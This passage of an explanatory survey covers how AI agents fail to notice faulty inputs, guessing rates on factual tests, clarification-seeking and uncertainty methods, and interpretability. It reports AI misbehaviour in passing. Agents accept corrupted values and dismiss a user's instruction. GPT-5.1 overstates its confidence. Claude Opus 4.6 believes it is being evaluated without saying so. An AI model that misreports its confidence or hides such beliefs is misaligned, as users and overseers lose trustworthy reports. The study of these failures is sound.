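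A failed run alone does not show whether the agent could have done the task with better information. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran each task once with its original inputs and 12 more times, each with one input altered. The altered input was the user's request, the written procedure, the notes from earlier conversation or the descriptions of the agent's tools. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or inserted something false. A separate model checked that the task could still be solved.

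Ten models each attempted 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and 25 tasks that required various software applications. The alterations lowered the average score by 22% on the professional tasks and 26% on the software tasks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have almost equal scores on a general capability index, yet on the professional tasks Pro lost 4% of its score and Flash lost 47%.

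Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value, a conclusion or its answer might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In one, it clearly said there was a problem, then gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward.

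One failure shows how strong the clues could be. An agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer. Investors valued the buyer at 17.1 times its operating earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The added value was therefore

$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes but left it in a set of slides it could read. The user had also asked the agent to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which would have been pointless if the multiples did not matter. The agent dismissed this request as irrelevant and reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is only the purchase price.

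Some false inputs give no such clue. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, whereas removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. The comparison is rough because each figure is based on only about 20 alterations. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents can notice or work around a missing tool, while a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. The agent then sees nothing surprising, just as the Aitions' ritual never surprised them.

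The close reading supports narrower conclusions than the scores do. It covers only one model, which Xu and colleagues chose because its score fell the most on the professional tasks. They did not read its successful runs in the same way, so it may have voiced doubts more often when it recovered. They counted only doubts that the agent put into words. Each model also attempted each version of a task only once, so some of the 30 failures may owe more to chance than to the alteration.

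Xu and colleagues also report that no agent in the 30 runs voiced a suspicion that somebody had altered an input. This is less worrying than the 27 silent runs, because an agent can notice that its notes and the user's request don't fit together without suspecting tampering.

### Guessing at a missing fact

A model can understand a question perfectly well and simply not know the answer, which is ordinary uncertainty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models handle this. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test with about 6,000 difficult factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. The firm calls the resulting figure a hallucination rate, but it is in effect a guessing rate:

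$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a guessing rate of 50%. The rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge, because it leaves out correct answers. It also counts a wrong answer as a guess even when the model has learned something false and is confident in it.

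Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, the lowest guessing rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was only 46. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 10%, which gives a guessing rate of around 69%. Carbon knew less than Fable but was much better at recognizing what it did not know. Its net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong.

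A lab can change this behaviour quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. These September rates are not directly comparable with the October ones, because Artificial Analysis' October update to the test removed questions that had become too easy.

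### Whether the two abilities go together

One might expect a model that admits ignorance to object to nonsense too, since both require it to resist producing an answer. Claude Opus 4.1 fits this expectation. It led Artificial Analysis' first ranking in November 2025, which the firm attributed to a low guessing rate. On BullshitBench it rejected 43% of the questions, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o3 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

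GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer, yet it coped well with altered inputs in Xu and colleagues' experiment. It lost 6% of its score on the professional tasks and 13% on the software tasks, the third-smallest and second-smallest losses of the ten models. A model can evidently be very bad at admitting that it lacks a fact and still be fairly good at completing a task with faulty instructions. However, the experiment measured whether GPT-5.6 Sol finished the tasks, not whether it noticed the faults.

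The Claude models' later record is also mixed. They led BullshitBench in early 2026, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, but Fable 5.1 had a high guessing rate that autumn. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model can have one of these abilities without the other. If it answers the question about indentation and variable names with "I don't know what the shares are", it has admitted ignorance and would do well on the guessing test, but it has also accepted that the shares exist. Another model may see at once that the question is absurd and still invent a date when somebody asks about an obscure treaty. Training a model to decline when it is unsure may therefore do little to help it notice that a question, or its own view of a task, rests on a mistake.

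### The hypothesis that nobody supplied

In each of these tests, someone other than the model already knew what it was missing. Gostev knew what was wrong with his questions, and Artificial Analysis had the answers to its own. Xu and colleagues made sure that every altered task still had a solution. In most of Wang and colleagues' runs, the record contained evidence against the error that a careful reader could find. An agent that failed had usually not used something available to it.

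The original repair agent had a harder problem. Its readings did not include the building's voltage, and nobody had planted a contradiction for it to find. The only sign that something was wrong with its picture was that all three hypotheses predicted the readings badly. None of these tests measures whether a language model would notice the poor fit, conclude that the cause was probably something it had not considered, and say so before replacing the bearing.

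The closest cases may be the 27 runs in which Claude found no contrary evidence before the failure. But Wang and colleagues did not examine whether the agents in those runs lacked a hypothesis, and some may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a made-up fact that nothing later contradicted. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not answer this question either, since networks that share a wrong assumption can agree.

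A direct test would give an agent a fault whose true cause it had not considered, along with readings that fit none of the usual causes. It would also need ordinary faults with slightly odd readings, to measure how often the agent rejects a list of causes that contains the right one. Such a test is hard to build because language models were trained on text about almost everything, including voltage dips. A tester can check whether a model suggests the dip without being prompted, but a model that does no longer needs to notice that a hypothesis is missing.

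One way around this would be to train a model only on texts written before a discovery. Those texts could include Newtonian physics and the measurements of Mercury's orbit but not general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The test would be whether the model concluded that no available explanation of Mercury's orbit was adequate, while still accepting Newton's account of the orbits his theory predicts well.

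## How an agent could report confusion

A model trained only on texts from before 1915 might conclude that no available explanation of Mercury's orbit was adequate. It would still have to tell the people relying on it, which it could not do with a single confidence figure.

Like the repair agent's 98%, a report of 50% for each of two hypotheses does not show how well either one fits the evidence. The agent may have an adequate model and need only more readings, or both hypotheses may fit badly and it may need a different hypothesis.

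A single probability also doesn't show how much the agent expects it to change. The forum post *Is your uncertainty resolvable?* contrasts being 75% sure that one will eventually be 99% sure with being 80% sure that one will eventually be 90% sure. An agent that is 75% confident today could be in either state, if its confidence would otherwise fall to 3% in the first case or 15% in the second. The difference matters for plans that need near-certainty.

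### What a fuller report could contain

A more useful report would have five parts. The table shows what the original repair agent could have written before it replaced the bearing. The example assumes that the agent has the repair records described earlier, that the pressure stayed normal until the pump stopped, and that after two of the shutdowns the motor turned for a minute without moving any water.

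| Part of the report | The repair agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Probabilities if the cause is on the list | Worn bearing 98%, blocked filter 1%, failing winding 1% |
| Fit of the best hypothesis | Readings 10,000 times less probable than a worn bearing's typical readings |
| Probability that no listed cause is right | About 95%, based on records of earlier faults |
| Observation that does not fit | Pressure was normal until the pump stopped |
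| Terms that have become unclear | Is the pump "running" if the motor turns but no water flows? |

The overall probability of a worn bearing is then 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%. At the earlier prices, replacing the bearing is worth $680 if the owner relies on the 98% alone, but −$251 if the owner uses the full report. An inspection is worth $400, so the full report changes the better choice from replacement to inspection.

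The agent can find the observation that does not fit by checking each reading separately. Suppose that if a bearing is worn, typical vibration and pressure readings each have a probability of 1/5 and a typical temperature reading has a probability of 1/4, which multiply to 1/100. If the actual pressure reading had a probability of 1/50,000 and the other two were typical, the product would be 1 in a million, and the drop would be entirely due to pressure. Naming the reading that does not fit may be the most useful part of the agent's report, because the reader may have the hypothesis that the agent lacks. An electrician would learn little from "98% worn bearing" but might recognize a sudden stop at normal pressure as a power problem.

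An agent can work out the fit and the odd reading from the hypotheses it already has, even if it does not suspect that one is missing. The probability that no listed cause is right is harder to estimate. Without records, the repair agent's figure could be 1.5% or 94%, depending on its guess about the catch-all, so it would do better to report the range or leave the line blank. The question about "running" requires the agent to notice that two interpretations of its goal no longer agree.

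### Agents that decide when to ask

A language model can be asked to write down its uncertainty as it works. This is simpler than calculating the probability of its observations under a list of explicit hypotheses, which language models do not usually do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model give two figures at each step. Action confidence is how sure it is that its next action will help. Request uncertainty is how incomplete the user's request seems, from 0 (one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing). If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask the user for clarification instead of acting. If an agent shopping for a shirt gave only a single figure, low confidence could mean either that the shop sells many similar shirts or that the user never gave a size.

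Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. "Put a mug on the desk", for instance, might become "put a mug somewhere". Five language models tried the two-signal method and two methods with a single confidence figure. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were justified) and recall (the share of incomplete requests that it asked about):

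$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The results in the table are averages over the five models. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent was right to ask or right not to. The last row is a calculated comparison with an agent that asks every time.

| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: accuracy | Household: F1 | Household: accuracy |
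|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One figure, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two signals | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separating the signals was clearly helpful. But on the shopping tasks, the two-signal agents were no more accurate than an agent that always asks, and their F1 score was lower. Results also varied greatly between models. GLM-4.7 was right on 72% of the shopping tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 21%, while GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests.

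GPT-5.1's stated confidence was unreliable too. It exceeded the model's success rate with every method and on every set of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. On the ordinary household tasks, combining the confidence figures from a whole run predicted success less well than combining random numbers. A successful run had a 90% chance of scoring higher than a failed one using the stated figures, and a 94% chance using random numbers. Random numbers did so well because failed runs were longer and the combined score tends to fall with length.

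Matsnev also found that average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two signals, and suggests that the extra questions use up the model's limited reasoning. A drop that small could be chance, but GPT-5.1's drop from 32% to 19% on a set of website tasks is less likely to be.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) study longer tasks, which may take an agent hundreds of actions. They remove one or two pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context, then run agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information matters. Agents always fail some of the 285 altered tasks, succeed only sometimes at others, and in others reliably work out what is missing. The agents can ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that has the original instructions.

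The table shows three of the five models on two of the three task collections. "Success" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded, and the arrow shows the effect of letting the agent ask.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Tool-use tasks: success | Coding tasks: runs with a question | Coding tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
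| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the tool-use tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Agents are sometimes right not to ask, since they could reliably infer the missing information in 35 of the 100 coding tasks. Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can cause agents more trouble than deleting it, because they confidently assume they know which file is meant.

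How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of how much it doubts, because it also depends on the agent's instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions about the tool-use tasks when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. In Sikes and Sreedharan's *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models had to work out which goals a user had left unstated. Unsurprisingly, none asked a question unless told to, because the prompt asked directly for the answer. When told to ask, they did much better on some types of problem.

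All three studies concern missing information about what the user wants. The user knows the answer, and the agent only has to realize it should ask. Asking partly addresses the last line of the repair agent's report, because the owner can say what "running" means. It doesn't help when the agent lacks a hypothesis, because the owner doesn't know why the pump stops either.

### Passing on the chance that every answer is wrong

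The closest of these systems to one that reports a missing hypothesis is *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which carries uncertainty from one step of a task to the next. If an early step passes on only its answer, later steps may treat a guess as a fact. LProp instead passes on several candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed record of the model's internal activity. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities. In simplified form, the new probability of candidate *i* is

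$$w_i \propto \big[(1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,p_i\big]\,e^{\rho_i}$$

where *b*ᵢ is the inherited probability, *p*ᵢ is the probability based on the new evidence, α is the weight on *p*ᵢ, and ρᵢ is a further adjustment for that candidate.

One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. The model reads half of the passages and generates four answers. LProp merges any duplicates and adds a category, OTHER, for any other answer. Suppose all four answers are the same, and that answer starts at 60% and OTHER at 40%. If α is zero and the new evidence gives the answer an adjustment of −1.25 and OTHER none, the answer falls to 30% and OTHER rises to 70%.

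LProp can therefore record that its list is probably bad. But it cannot choose OTHER, so it gives the 30% answer and reports an uncertainty of 70%. It would report the same uncertainty if OTHER had no probability and the four answers had 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. LProp's internal probabilities distinguish a missing answer from a hard choice between listed answers, but the number it reports does not. It also cannot recover an answer that was not on the original list.

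LProp learns how much probability to give OTHER from training questions with known answers, much as the repair agent relied on its records. After setting aside the 30% of HotpotQA questions it was least sure of, LProp with Qwen3-8B answered 62% correctly, compared with 58% for the best rival method. This score measures the quality of the chosen answers, not whether OTHER's probability was accurate.

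### What scoring rewards

An agent has little reason to report confusion if its training and tests penalize it for doing so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, so "I don't know" is never the best reply. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

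They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An agent whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An agent that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline to answer.

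This discourages guessing, but it does not stop an agent that is confident and confused. At 98% confidence, the repair agent expects to gain 0.8 points by answering "worn bearing", so it answers and loses 9. Such losses could teach it to distrust its confidence, but only if its training included enough faults with unlisted causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. The repair agent's "I don't know" could mean that it cannot choose between three causes or that it doubts all of them, and the test would give both the same score.

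A tester could instead ask the agent for the probability of "none of these" and score it by its squared error. If the cause turns out not to be on the list, an agent that said 95% has a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, and one that said 1.5% has a squared error of 0.97. But the tester can't calculate the score until someone supplies the right answer or rules out every listed one.

Waiting for answers can also bias the scores. Suppose 20 of 100 faults have unlisted causes, and engineers eventually confirm all 80 listed causes but only 5 of the unlisted ones. Unlisted causes make up 5 of the 85 scored cases, or about 6%. An agent that always reports 6% will score better than one that reports the true 20%, so the scoring rewards agents for understating the chance that their list is wrong. Using only questions with known answers avoids this, but then someone already knows every hypothesis the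 agent is missing. The fit of the best hypothesis is easier to check, because anyone with the agent's hypotheses and readings can recalculate it immediately.

### Reading confusion from internal activity

Researchers could also try to detect confusion inside the model instead of relying on its report. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic is putting more effort into inspecting its models' internal activity. As models do more of their thinking without writing it out, reading their answers and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

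A model's internal activity contains information about its errors. Shi and colleagues trained a separate component of their system to predict whether a fixed answer was wrong, using this activity and statistics about the generated text. On HotpotQA, the component rated a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 81% of the time with one model and 90% with another. A method that measures how much ten sampled attempts disagree in meaning reached 75% and 83%. However, the component's output is again a single number, which does not show whether the model lacked a fact or a hypothesis.

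Turning an agent's internal activity into text could reveal more than the agent reports. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activity. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. The same method might show that an agent had noticed an odd pressure reading and left it out of its report.

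However, the descriptions are not transcripts of thought, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the network they come from, so auditors need to confirm them independently. It also warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would encourage them to satisfy the reader. Lindsey writes that concern about unspoken thinking makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity.

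An agent that hasn't noticed anything wrong is a harder case. The original repair agent had no unspoken doubt about its list that anyone could translate. But if MacFarlane is right that Fred's confusion consists in having one mental file for information from two ants, confused concepts may still leave a trace. Researchers could feed an agent readings from two pumps through one channel and check whether it stores them all as facts about a single pump. If it does, that would be evidence of a confusion that the agent could not report itself.
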